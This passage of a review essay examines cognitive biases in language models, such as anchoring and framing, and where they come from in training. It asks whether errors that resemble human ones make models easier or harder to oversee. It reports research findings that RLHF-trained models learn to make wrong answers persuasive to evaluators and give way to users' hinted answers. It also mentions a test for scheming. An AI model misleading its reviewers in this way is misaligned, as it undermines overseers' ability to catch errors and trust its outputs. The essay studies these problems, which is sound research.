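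A fairer test compares a reasoning model with the model it came from. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, did this with simulated haggling over 161 items from online classified adverts. In some runs, they told the seller to open above its target price. They scored the buyer's result as

(highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

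For one apartment, the buyer's target was 1,530 dollars and the highest acceptable price under the formula was 2,244. When GPT-4o played both buyer and seller, the agreed price rose from 2,150 to 2,450 when the seller used the tactic, and the buyer's score fell from 0.13 to −0.29.

As buyers, Qwen2.5 lost an average of 0.41 points to the tactic, and QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26. When the researchers warned the buyer about the tactic, the losses fell to 0.20 and zero. Without a warning, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. With a warning, o1 did better, losing 0.20 against GPT-4o's 0.32. Reasoning therefore helped QwQ with or without a warning, but helped o1 only with one. A buyer can also learn something from a high opening price about what the seller may accept, so paying more is not wholly an error. Takenami and colleagues are therefore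 measuring bargaining skill as well as resistance to an anchor.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024). Lou and Sun gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a low or a high hint on 62 questions from a prediction game, about things like stock prices and the weather. Answers moved against the hints in only 11 of 162 comparisons on questions with a useful background fact, and 9 of those 11 came from GPT-3.5. They conclude that stronger models are more consistently anchored, but this doesn't show that stronger models are anchored more strongly. GPT-3.5's answers were more scattered, which makes a shift harder to detect, and GPT-4's average anchoring index was 0.45, below the 0.61 for people on the same questions.

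Many of the hints were also worth using. Last week's high and low prices are evidence about next week's price, and so is another player's forecast if the prompt presents that player as an expert. The models showed no consistent anchoring on the eight questions whose background fact was irrelevant. More troublingly, Lou and Sun found that telling the models to ignore the expert did not help. In one question, the expert forecast a temperature in Ottawa of either 60 or 76 degrees Fahrenheit, and GPT-4o's average answers under the two forecasts were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help either. Someone who needs an independent estimate from such a model would have to remove the forecast from the prompt.

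These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Lou and Sun tested no reasoning models and mostly used relevant hints. In November 2026, Jhang tested recent models with numbers labelled as random. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had small average anchoring indices. Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning turned off, had an index of about 0.95. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

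The low anchoring figures for the newest models need careful interpretation. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for anchoring. As in Bose's tests, a random number should not shift a model's answer when the model can already recall the correct one. Stronger models probably do anchor less on most factual questions, but partly because they need to guess less often. People are more likely to want an estimate when nobody knows the answer, and there is little evidence that reasoning removes anchoring in those cases.

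### Have the models seen the puzzles before?

One objection to comparing models with humans is that the models' training data includes descriptions of these experiments. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 solved a famous card puzzle but failed when they reordered the cards. Memory could also produce the split that Bini and colleagues report, in which models look rational in their beliefs and human in their preferences. Textbooks explain the right answer to a probability puzzle, but for a choice between gambles they mostly report what the majority chose. A model that had learned both would show this split without having either trait.

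Researchers can answer this objection by testing models on material they can't have memorised. The forecasting task used newly generated random series, and the large models still made better one-step forecasts than the small ones. Jhang wrote new scenarios to test whether models neglect base rates. If 1 per cent of cases are positive, and a test detects 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, a flagged case has an 8.3 per cent chance of being positive. People who neglect the base rate give answers much nearer 90 per cent. All six model set-ups came so close to the right answers that Jhang's test could not distinguish one set-up from another.

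Models can also make human-like errors on newly worded problems. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built 1,920 logic problems by putting unrelated nouns, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, into the 64 possible forms of a two-premise argument. They compared 139 people with Google's PaLM 2 models, which had not been trained on human feedback. On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about three quarters of the time. The forms the models failed on were also hard for people.

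For example, if no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which only 3 per cent of people gave. The models also did very badly on this form, and the larger ones did worse. Across all 27 forms, the larger models' pattern of confident mistakes was also closer to the human one. A model can therefore make fewer errors than people while its remaining errors become more like theirs.

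Changing the nouns does not completely rule out memory, since logicians have written about these forms for centuries and Bayes' rule problems are common too. But a learned method or mistake that carries over to new cases is still a real ability or weakness. The objection does undermine any score based only on the published puzzles. This applies to most of the 16 questions in Bini and colleagues, especially the preference questions, where the only new test is a weak one using stock charts.

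### Do the results depend on the prompt?

A second objection is that a small change in the prompt can create or remove a bias. Moving from one estimate to five increased anchoring in one of the models Jhang tested and reduced it in another. Eisape and colleagues found that when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, the PaLM 2 models almost never answered "nothing follows", although that was correct for 37 of the 64 syllogism forms. Wording the question differently could produce that answer. Studies also disagree on the direction of the status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Jhang cites one study in which models on average preferred change and another in which they preferred the current state.

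Defenders of the comparison can partly answer objections about wording by pointing out that people's answers depend on it too, and that a framing effect is by definition a response to wording. But in people, describing an outcome as a gain or a loss shifts answers in a known direction, so a reviewer can anticipate the effect. If a change in the answer format raises anchoring in one model and lowers it in another, a reviewer cannot use human psychology to predict which will happen.

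A better reply is that some effects survive changes in the prompt. Lou and Sun tried four prompting strategies on the questions with expert forecasts, and the answers still followed the forecasts. Bini and colleagues found that asking the model to be rational moved results by about 4 points, far less than the 41-point difference between model generations on belief questions. But giving the model a summary of human mistakes moved preference answers by 29 points, about as much as the difference between generations. The finding about beliefs therefore depends less on the prompt than the one about preferences. A bias score is most useful to a reviewer when the test used the kind of prompt the model receives in practice.

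### Can a system without cognition have a cognitive bias?

Torrielli (2024) argues in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* that language models cannot have cognitive biases, because these come from cognitive processes such as perception, memory and problem-solving. On this view, models have no such processes and only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Torrielli calls what researchers observe "language bias", which models take from their training data.

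The usual reply is that "cognitive bias" describes behaviour. If a bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, anyone can measure it without settling whether a model thinks. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* takes this position, using the human anchoring index without assuming that the same process causes anchoring in models. Psychologists have likewise measured anchoring in people, though they still disagree about whether it happens because people start from the anchor and adjust too little, or because the anchor brings to mind information that fits it.

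Some of the evidence is also hard to reconcile with Torrielli's alternative. If models only reflected patterns in human writing, all their biases should have human counterparts. But Cheung and colleagues found that a model with chatbot training leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people lack and that the model's pretrained version did not show.

The objection is stronger when applied to explanations of the bias. In people, anchoring is often attributed to quick intuition that slower thought can correct, which suggests asking models to take more care. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports that telling two small models to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 35 to 37 per cent in one and from 40 to 43 in the other. A two-stage prompt that made the model set out a standard before answering helped the first model but not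 the second. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces how an anchor influences the answer inside several models and finds that the pathways differ between model families and change when models are trained to follow instructions. The label "anchoring" therefore helps predict which way a model's estimate will move, but not which remedy will work.

### Whether the split explains the claim that bias grows

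Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that bias grows with each generation of models, while Knipper and colleagues found that larger models give fewer biased answers. The results from Bini and colleagues suggest how both could be true. Human-like preferences could grow while mistaken beliefs decline, and the result of a test that mixes the two would depend on how much of each it includes.

But the evidence for growing bias that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite concerns how models judge people and groups, which Bini and colleagues did not test. A stereotype is closer to a belief than to a preference, so a simple reading of the split between the two implies that stereotyping should be fading. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the trend depends on whether someone can check the answer to a question. Training can reward the right answer to a probability problem, but there is no answer key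 for how much risk to take or which of two equally good applicants seems more capable. Neither research group has tested this explanation, and it has exceptions in both directions. The large models' five-step forecasts were biased even though the right answer could be computed, and Lee and colleagues found less omission bias in larger models even though moral dilemmas have no answer key.

The claim about preferences also rests on comparing only two successive generations of models, in four families, the newest from 2024. Jhang tested 2026 models by having them estimate quantities and probabilities. Even on the questions about defaults and the status quo, the models estimated how likely an option was to be better for someone else. The results support the view that errors of belief have shrunk, at least on problems with a standard method, but they don't show whether newer models still choose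 between gambles as people do.

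## Two arguments about what human-like errors do to oversight

Researchers disagree about whether human-like errors make a model easier or harder to check.

Suppose a firm asks a model to estimate the cost of rewiring an office building, and the right answer is $600,000. The request also mentions that the firm spent $400,000 on a car park last year, which has nothing to do with wiring. That number pulls the model's estimate halfway towards it, to $500,000, which is about as far as anchors usually pull people's estimates. The manager who reviews the estimate has read the same request and would have guessed $510,000, so the model's answer looks about right and the manager approves it.

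### The argument that human-like errors help

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, treat models' mistakes as a security problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People's mistakes follow patterns that other people can guess. Mistakes tend to come at the edge of what someone knows, and in clusters, so one mistake in calculus suggests there will be more. They increase with tiredness and distraction. People who are out of their depth also often say that they don't know.
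2. Institutions have built checks around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments, and accountants use double-entry bookkeeping.
3. Language models' mistakes mostly lack these patterns. They turn up at seemingly random times in every subject, and the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong.
4. To the extent that a model errs as people do, the existing checks will work on it.
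5. Developers should therefore try to make models' mistakes more human-like, and also build new checks for the mistakes that are not.

Schneier and Sanders suggest making models' mistakes more human-like by adapting training on human feedback to penalize mistakes more when people find them less intelligible. Kahneman proposed a similar standard, under which a machine may make mistakes that a person might make, but not ones that people would find absurd. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) describe this standard as a modern Turing test in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*.

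The firm in the example has probably employed estimators who relied on the last number they had heard. It may therefore already compare each estimate with the cost per square metre of earlier jobs, or get a second estimate from someone who has not read the request. Either check could expose the model's figure of 500,000, although nobody designed it for models. If the model had instead mistaken the building's postcode for the number of sockets, the firm would have no check designed for that mistake.

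Schneier and Sanders mainly use "human-like mistakes" to mean mistakes that occur where people make them and come with similar warnings. Most bias tests instead measure whether the model gives the same wrong answer as people. The model's estimate of 500,000 is human-like in that sense, but a human estimator might have added that wiring was not their field, and the manager would then have checked more carefully. If training only replaced strange answers with familiar ones, it would remove a sign that might have alerted a reviewer, without making the model any more likely to admit doubt.

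Schneier and Sanders's claim that models' mistakes lack human patterns is about models from early 2025, and they qualify it themselves. They note that people's survey answers also change with the wording, and that models guess familiar place names much as people say whatever comes to mind first. Later work supports the claim in part. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations. They calculated how much of each model's error came from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent bias. This share rose as the models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

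However, a model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts without its mistakes being spread evenly across subjects. It could be erratic only on hard questions, as people often are.

Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, though people would find being asked this way too annoying to put up with. This method reduces scatter but does not correct a bias that all the answers share. Suppose the model estimates the cost of wiring at 480,000, 500,000 and 520,000 dollars. If every version of the question mentions the car park, the average is still 100,000 dollars too low.

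Models' strengths and weaknesses may also be becoming more human-like. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of how uneven a model's abilities are by human standards. They express the model's score on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, then take the standard deviation of those scores across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, giving an index of 0.91. These two tasks illustrate the method but are too few to establish a trend. A low index also doesn't show which questions within a task the model gets wrong, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

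*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) applies a version of the proposal to image classifiers. Its method finds and corrects "non-human" errors, meaning severe or illogical ones, without altering the underlying model. On a set of skin-lesion images, it reduced these errors by 34.1 per cent. In the medical tests, it also often turned the remaining errors into plausible confusions, which the paper counts as safer. That is reasonable if plausible errors do less damage, but they are also harder to spot than absurd ones, and the paper reports how many errors of each type occurred rather than how many a doctor would catch.

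### The argument that shared errors hurt

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) raised the opposite concern early on. People's judgements of what is better or worse reflect their cognitive biases, and a model trained on those judgements may have no standard of truth other than the answers people say are best.

Irving and Askell were mainly discussing debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. A biased judge could still reach sound verdicts if they were willing to adjust once someone pointed out the bias. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and reject the arguments against it, and the models would then learn to win by exploiting that weakness. Irving and Askell expected debate to work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this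 just an intuition. In the wiring example, a second model could point out that the 400,000 dollars paid for a car park. If the manager then revised the estimate, the shared bias would do no lasting harm.

Irving later helped write a more detailed version of the argument at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Developers would rely on this research to decide whether the next system was safe. Many of the tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people judge them badly in systematic ways. Applied to oversight in general, the argument is:

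1. On some tasks, people's judgement is wrong in a consistent direction, and reviewers share many of the same biases.
2. A reviewer who has the same bias as the model finds its wrong answer natural, and may take their agreement as confirmation.
3. Training on human feedback rewards the answers that reviewers approve, whether or not they are correct. It discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
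4. The remaining mistakes are therefore mostly ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch.
5. Adding more reviewers, or more work by the same model, gives less assurance than it seems to, because they tend to be wrong together.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss biases that reviewers share with one another. The second step applies the same reasoning to a model and its reviewer.

The third and fourth steps imply that the errors left after training are harder to catch on average, but not that more errors get past reviewers. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers notice 90 per cent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they notice 10 per cent. They catch 74 of the 100. If training removes exactly those 74, the model still makes 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers catch only about 35 per cent of these 26, but the number they miss falls from 26 to 17. More errors would get through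 only if something else changed. For example, the model could learn new errors that look right, or reviewers could become careless because they so rarely find anything.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence that models learn to make wrong answers look right. Training on human feedback increased evaluators' approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct, and evaluators accepted a substantially larger share of the wrong ones. In a question-answering task, they were more often completely confident that an incorrect argument was correct. When models trained with a more accurate reward were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding flawed judgements rather than from reward-based training itself.

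Training can exploit a reviewer's bias even if the model doesn't share it. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The tasks and the evaluation forms both changed between rounds, so we can't tell how much of this came from the density of the tasks. Whatever the cause, training can exploit a preference for fluent writing. Similarly, a model might answer 500,000 dollars without being anchored, because its raters had approved estimates close to numbers they had just read.

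Review can also create a shared error. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that people rely heavily on the first information they receive from others when making a decision. A manager who had never heard of the car park could therefore anchor on the model's 500,000.

Extra reviewers help less if they have the same bias. If three managers each have a 60 per cent chance of missing the error, all three will miss it about 22 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 60 per cent of the time if they all miss it for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe but may all depend on one assumption. Someone who treats them as independent findings will be overconfident.

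How much this matters depends on whether anyone discovers the error later. The firm will discover an error in the wiring estimate when the invoices arrive, and can adjust its next estimate. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases without such feedback, because a developer might learn that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

### Unfamiliar errors can also pass

Bowkis and colleagues also warn of "alien mistakes", which reviewers may struggle to identify because they do not resemble human ones. They do not conclude that models should err less like people. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it, even though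 it is easy to correct.

On this point, Bowkis and colleagues agree with Schneier and Sanders. Their two concerns are compatible, because a reviewer can miss both an error that looks right and an error in a place the reviewer never checks. The anchored estimate is an example of the first. The postcode that the model read as a number of sockets might be an example of the second, if it is in row 340 of a spreadsheet and raises the total by a believable amount. Anyone would catch it if it raised the total to nine million dollars. An anchored estimate is less likely to look obviously wrong, because the same anchor affects what the reviewer finds believable.

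Making a model more human-like would therefore replace some missed errors with others. Whether this improved oversight would depend on how many of the strange errors go unnoticed and how many of the familiar ones existing checks catch.

### Foreseeing an error and noticing it

Both arguments depend on what it means for an error to be familiar. A person can foresee an error, by knowing that a model tends to go wrong in a certain way or on a certain kind of task, without noticing when a particular output is wrong. The manager may know that people and models both anchor and still see nothing odd about 500,000 dollars, because the manager's own idea of a reasonable price came from the same request.

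Foreseeing an error therefore helps most when it leads to a check that does not depend on the reviewer's impression. Schneier and Sanders describe some checks of this kind, such as counting the instruments after an operation, which can reveal a missing clamp even if nobody suspects that anything is wrong. But they also mention copyediting and appeal courts, which depend on a second person's judgement and work only if that person does not make the same mistake. So familiarity with an error can help a firm design its checks, but may do little for a manager who only reads the estimate.

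Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes a similar gap in what users know. They need to know whether a model is reliable on the task in front of them, but they typically see only rough signals of its overall quality. The manager could correctly predict that a model will get one estimate in ten badly wrong and still not know which estimate is wrong.

An experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggests that errors can seem more predictable without becoming easier to notice. They gave people advice from artificial decision aids on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person in a photograph was over 21. The aids were equally accurate, but some made human-like errors, on the questions people found hardest, while others made errors on the questions people found easiest. People rated the aids with human-like errors as more predictable, by about 0.6 points on a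 five-point scale. When an aid disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43 per cent of the time if its errors were human-like and 26 per cent if its errors were on the easiest questions. They were more willing to follow the human-like aids whether the advice was right or wrong, and the study found no evidence that human-like errors helped them tell good advice from bad. The study did not test whether people could forecast the aids' answers, so the ratings show only that the aids felt predictable.

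Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also point out one advantage of shared errors, which is that they limit how much harm a model's advice can do. Suppose a person and a model would each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If they miss the same 20, the person scores 80 with or without the model's advice. If they miss different questions, the person could score 100 by taking only the good advice, or 60 by taking only the bad. Advice from a model with different weaknesses can therefore help more, but only if the person can tell when to follow it.

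Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe the same trade-off. A human-like system may be easier to predict, but a person working with it may do no better than either would alone. They also point out that a system can be predictable without being human-like. For example, people know what a calculator can do and rely on it without hesitation.

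This suggests aiming for errors that reviewers can foresee but rarely make themselves, rather than for human-like errors. If a model always left sales tax out of its estimates, for example, the error would be predictable and few managers would share it. Once the firm knew about it, anyone could add the tax. Morris and colleagues propose publishing profiles of models' strengths and weaknesses, partly so that users know what to expect. Such profiles could make errors easier to foresee without making the model share more of its reviewers' mistakes.

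### What each argument predicts

The two arguments lead to different predictions, which researchers can test by measuring how well people forecast a model's failures, how much its errors overlap with theirs, and what happens when they review its work. Some early results favour the view that shared errors hurt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), only 8.9 per cent of items were ones that people got right and the AI got wrong, though this share also shrinks as an AI becomes more accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people with assistance made errors more like the model's than people without it.

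| What researchers can measure | If human-like errors help | If shared errors hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People forecast a model's failures better when its errors are human-like, and catch more of them as a result | People may forecast failures better, but still miss the errors in particular outputs |
| Error correlation | A high correlation does little harm, because existing checks catch familiar errors | The higher the correlation, the lower the catch rate, and training on human feedback lowers it further |
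| Behaviour of assisted reviewers | Reviewers reject more wrong answers when the errors are of a familiar kind | Reviewers accept wrong answers that seem natural, and repeat more of the model's errors than they would make alone |

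## Whether the biases come from training text or from later training

A model can pick up a bias by copying how people write in its training text, or it can learn one later from ratings. A bias learned from ratings is fitted to the raters' judgement, so it is more likely to get past reviewers who judge as the raters did. The source also affects the remedy, because replacing a set of ratings costs far less than repeating pretraining.

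Most developers add instruction tuning between pretraining and training on ratings. In this step, a model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Much of the evidence compares instruction-tuned models with base models, which have had only pretraining, so it shows more about the effect of the example answers than about the effect of the ratings.

### The case for training text

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that bias follows from what a language model is. What people write depends on their thoughts and beliefs, so a model that predicts their text very well has probably captured some of these too, including their prejudices.

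Nothing in pretraining separates the patterns we want from the ones we don't. Resnik gives three true statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means and the second is a harmless generalisation, but it would be wrong to use the third to guess who at a party is a nurse. A model learns all three the same way, as regularities in the text.

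Resnik doubts that human feedback can fix this. It replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller number of raters, and developers also limit how far it can move the model from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

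Here β sets how much the ratings count. Suppose β is 1 and a base model gives a biased answer 80 per cent of the time and an unbiased one otherwise. If the unbiased answer receives one point more reward, the model still gives the biased answer about 60 per cent of the time after training. If raters can't tell the two answers apart, the rate stays at 80 per cent.

Biases from pretraining can also enter at the rating stage, because the second model that developers train to predict ratings usually starts out as a language model itself. Christian and colleagues describe two such models that one developer trained on the same ratings. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced this difference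 to the pretrained models.

However, these are differences in values, and Resnik writes about social prejudice, so neither paper shows that anchoring or framing effects come from training text. Anchoring is less obviously learned from text, because someone whose estimate was swayed by a number may never mention that number in writing.

### The case for later training

The main early evidence for later training comes from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023). One of its tests was for the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure thing. People tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 dollars. When the chances rise to 80 and 100 per cent, they tend to switch to the certain 3,000 dollars. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because multiplying both chances by the same number should not change which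 option is better.

The bias score is the share of answers in which the model chooses the 3,000 when it is certain, minus the share in which it chooses the 3,000 when it is not. The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00. A later version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Scores for belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rose similarly. On invalid arguments, they were 0.04, 0.55 and 0.65.

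A low score can also mean that a base model can't do the task. In another of the tests, the GPT-3 base model chose the last option almost every time, regardless of its content. Itzhak and colleagues therefore gave the base models a few unrelated example questions to show them the format. Most scores stayed low, but the certainty effect in the base version of Mistral, an open model, rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The instruction-tuned version had scored 0.29 without examples. For Mistral, at least, tuning may have taught the model how to answer this sort of question rather than given it the bias. OpenAI has not published exactly how the GPT-3 versions differ, which weakens that comparison too.

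Training on human ratings can pass the raters' biases on to a model, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out, but later training can also remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

### Swapping the tuning data

Two years later, three of the same researchers designed an experiment to separate the two sources. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used two open base models, each with its own instruction-tuning dataset: OLMo-7B with Tulu-2, and Google's T5-11B with Flan. The study measured 32 biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model's bias runs in the same direction as the human bias.

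The researchers first tuned each model on its own dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Changing the seed could alter a result considerably. OLMo's scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a study that tuned the model once could have reported an effect in either direction.

They then swapped the datasets, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If biases come from the tuning data, models tuned on the same dataset should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. These are some of the averages over three seeds:

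| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first three biases vary with the base model, while loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, varies with the dataset used for tuning. To compare models across all 32 biases, the researchers treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models tuned on the same dataset were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models tuned on different datasets. The base model therefore mattered more than the dataset, though models that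 shared either one did not cluster tightly.

This fits the earlier finding that base models show little bias. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on belief bias for valid arguments. Tuning brought out a bias, but its direction depended mostly on the base model.

The method may have favoured pretraining as the explanation. To save computing, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This lighter tuning leaves more of the base model in place. Google's own fully tuned T5 had a framing score of 0.44, far above the 0.11 in the table and close to the 0.35 of the original tuned OLMo, so the contrast in the framing row may come partly from the lighter tuning. However, models also grouped by base model when the researchers tested versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully tuned on shared datasets.

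Even so, the experiment doesn't settle whether training text or human ratings matter more. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, so text may not explain all of the effect of "pretraining". And the researchers swapped example answers, not human ratings.

### Following a model through its training

Some developers release copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a bias appears. Recent open models typically go through instruction tuning, then training on ranked pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

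Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested the four saved versions of OLMo-3-7B with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They counted a request as biased if one answer made up more than 65 per cent of 30 replies. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8 per cent after pretraining to 35.8 per cent after instruction tuning, 46.2 per cent after training on ranked pairs and 51.5 per cent at the end of training.

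They then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of requests with a favourite answer that persisted after this rewording rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent over training. Nearly all the growth was in favourites that depended on the original wording. The result suggests that tests with one fixed wording may overstate how much bias later training adds, although a favourite butterfly is not a cognitive bias in the usual sense.

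*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives the clearest case of a bias that comes from ranked answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a bias towards harmless options stayed flat through instruction tuning, then jumped when the model trained on ranked pairs. A related reasoning model went through the same stages but showed no jump. Its ranked pairs compared the quality of reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat responses. This suggests that the bias came from what the pairs rewarded rather than from the training method.

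Two studies of misleading hints, led by the same researchers, show how easily a comparison with a base model can go wrong. In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues added hints such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*). Four of five base models switched from a right answer to the hinted one at most 4 per cent as often as their tuned versions did. The researchers concluded that later training was largely responsible for the switching.

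By October, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) had identified a problem with such comparisons. Most base models rarely answer questions correctly in chat format, so there are few right answers for a hint to change. When the researchers gave them the questions as plain text, most base models followed the hints, and tuning reduced this tendency in four of six models. The researchers also tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary example answers that contained no hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Tuning seems to have extended an existing tendency to chat format.

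The hints had more effect after the final reinforcement learning stage than before it in 12 of 13 comparisons. That stage rewards answers that a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, can't be the only reason that models give in to users.

### How an anchor changes the probabilities

Anchoring also appears in models without chat training. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small pretrained models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100 per cent and used these to find the average answer, whereas most studies look only at the answer a model writes.

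Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 moved the typical model's average answer by about 7 points, so an anchor changes the probabilities behind a model's answer as well as the answer itself. People's estimates moved by 20 points in the original experiment on African countries, but that experiment used one question, and the models answered five different ones.

Whether the whole distribution moves is less clear. A model's average would also shift by about 7 points (0.13 × 55) if it repeated the anchor 13 per cent of the time and otherwise answered as before. Valencia-Clavijo often found differences across the 101 answers in statistical tests, but the probabilities of those answers all come from the same few prompts, so they are not independent observations.

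In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring depends on both a model's confidence and its later training. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when they were accurate. Training that makes a model more confident could therefore reduce anchoring without improving its answers. A reviewer who sees a model ignore an irrelevant number should not assume its answer is right.

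### What outsiders can't test

Researchers can't run these experiments on the largest commercial models, because the developers don't release the base models, the tuning data or the saved copies from each stage. They can only compare how the finished models behave. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in short passages and told them how many there were. When the stated number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models reported only about 0.2 more. These results can't show which part of training caused the difference, or whether the GPT and Claude models were anchored or just following instructions.

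Results from small open models may not carry over to larger ones either. The swapping experiment used models with 7 and 11 billion parameters. In the October study of hints, the final training stage had no effect on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it had also changed that model's weights only 1/45 as much as the 8-billion-parameter version's. This result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains a large model heavily at this stage.

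The effects of training text and later training are also becoming harder to separate. In the July study by Gupta and colleagues, the only base model that often followed hints was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which followed them about one and a half times as often as its tuned version. Alibaba had used earlier chat-trained Qwen models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the cause but could not test it. If they are right, a bias that one model learned from ratings can reach the next model through its training text, and anyone comparing that next model with its own base would wrongly trace the bias to pretraining.

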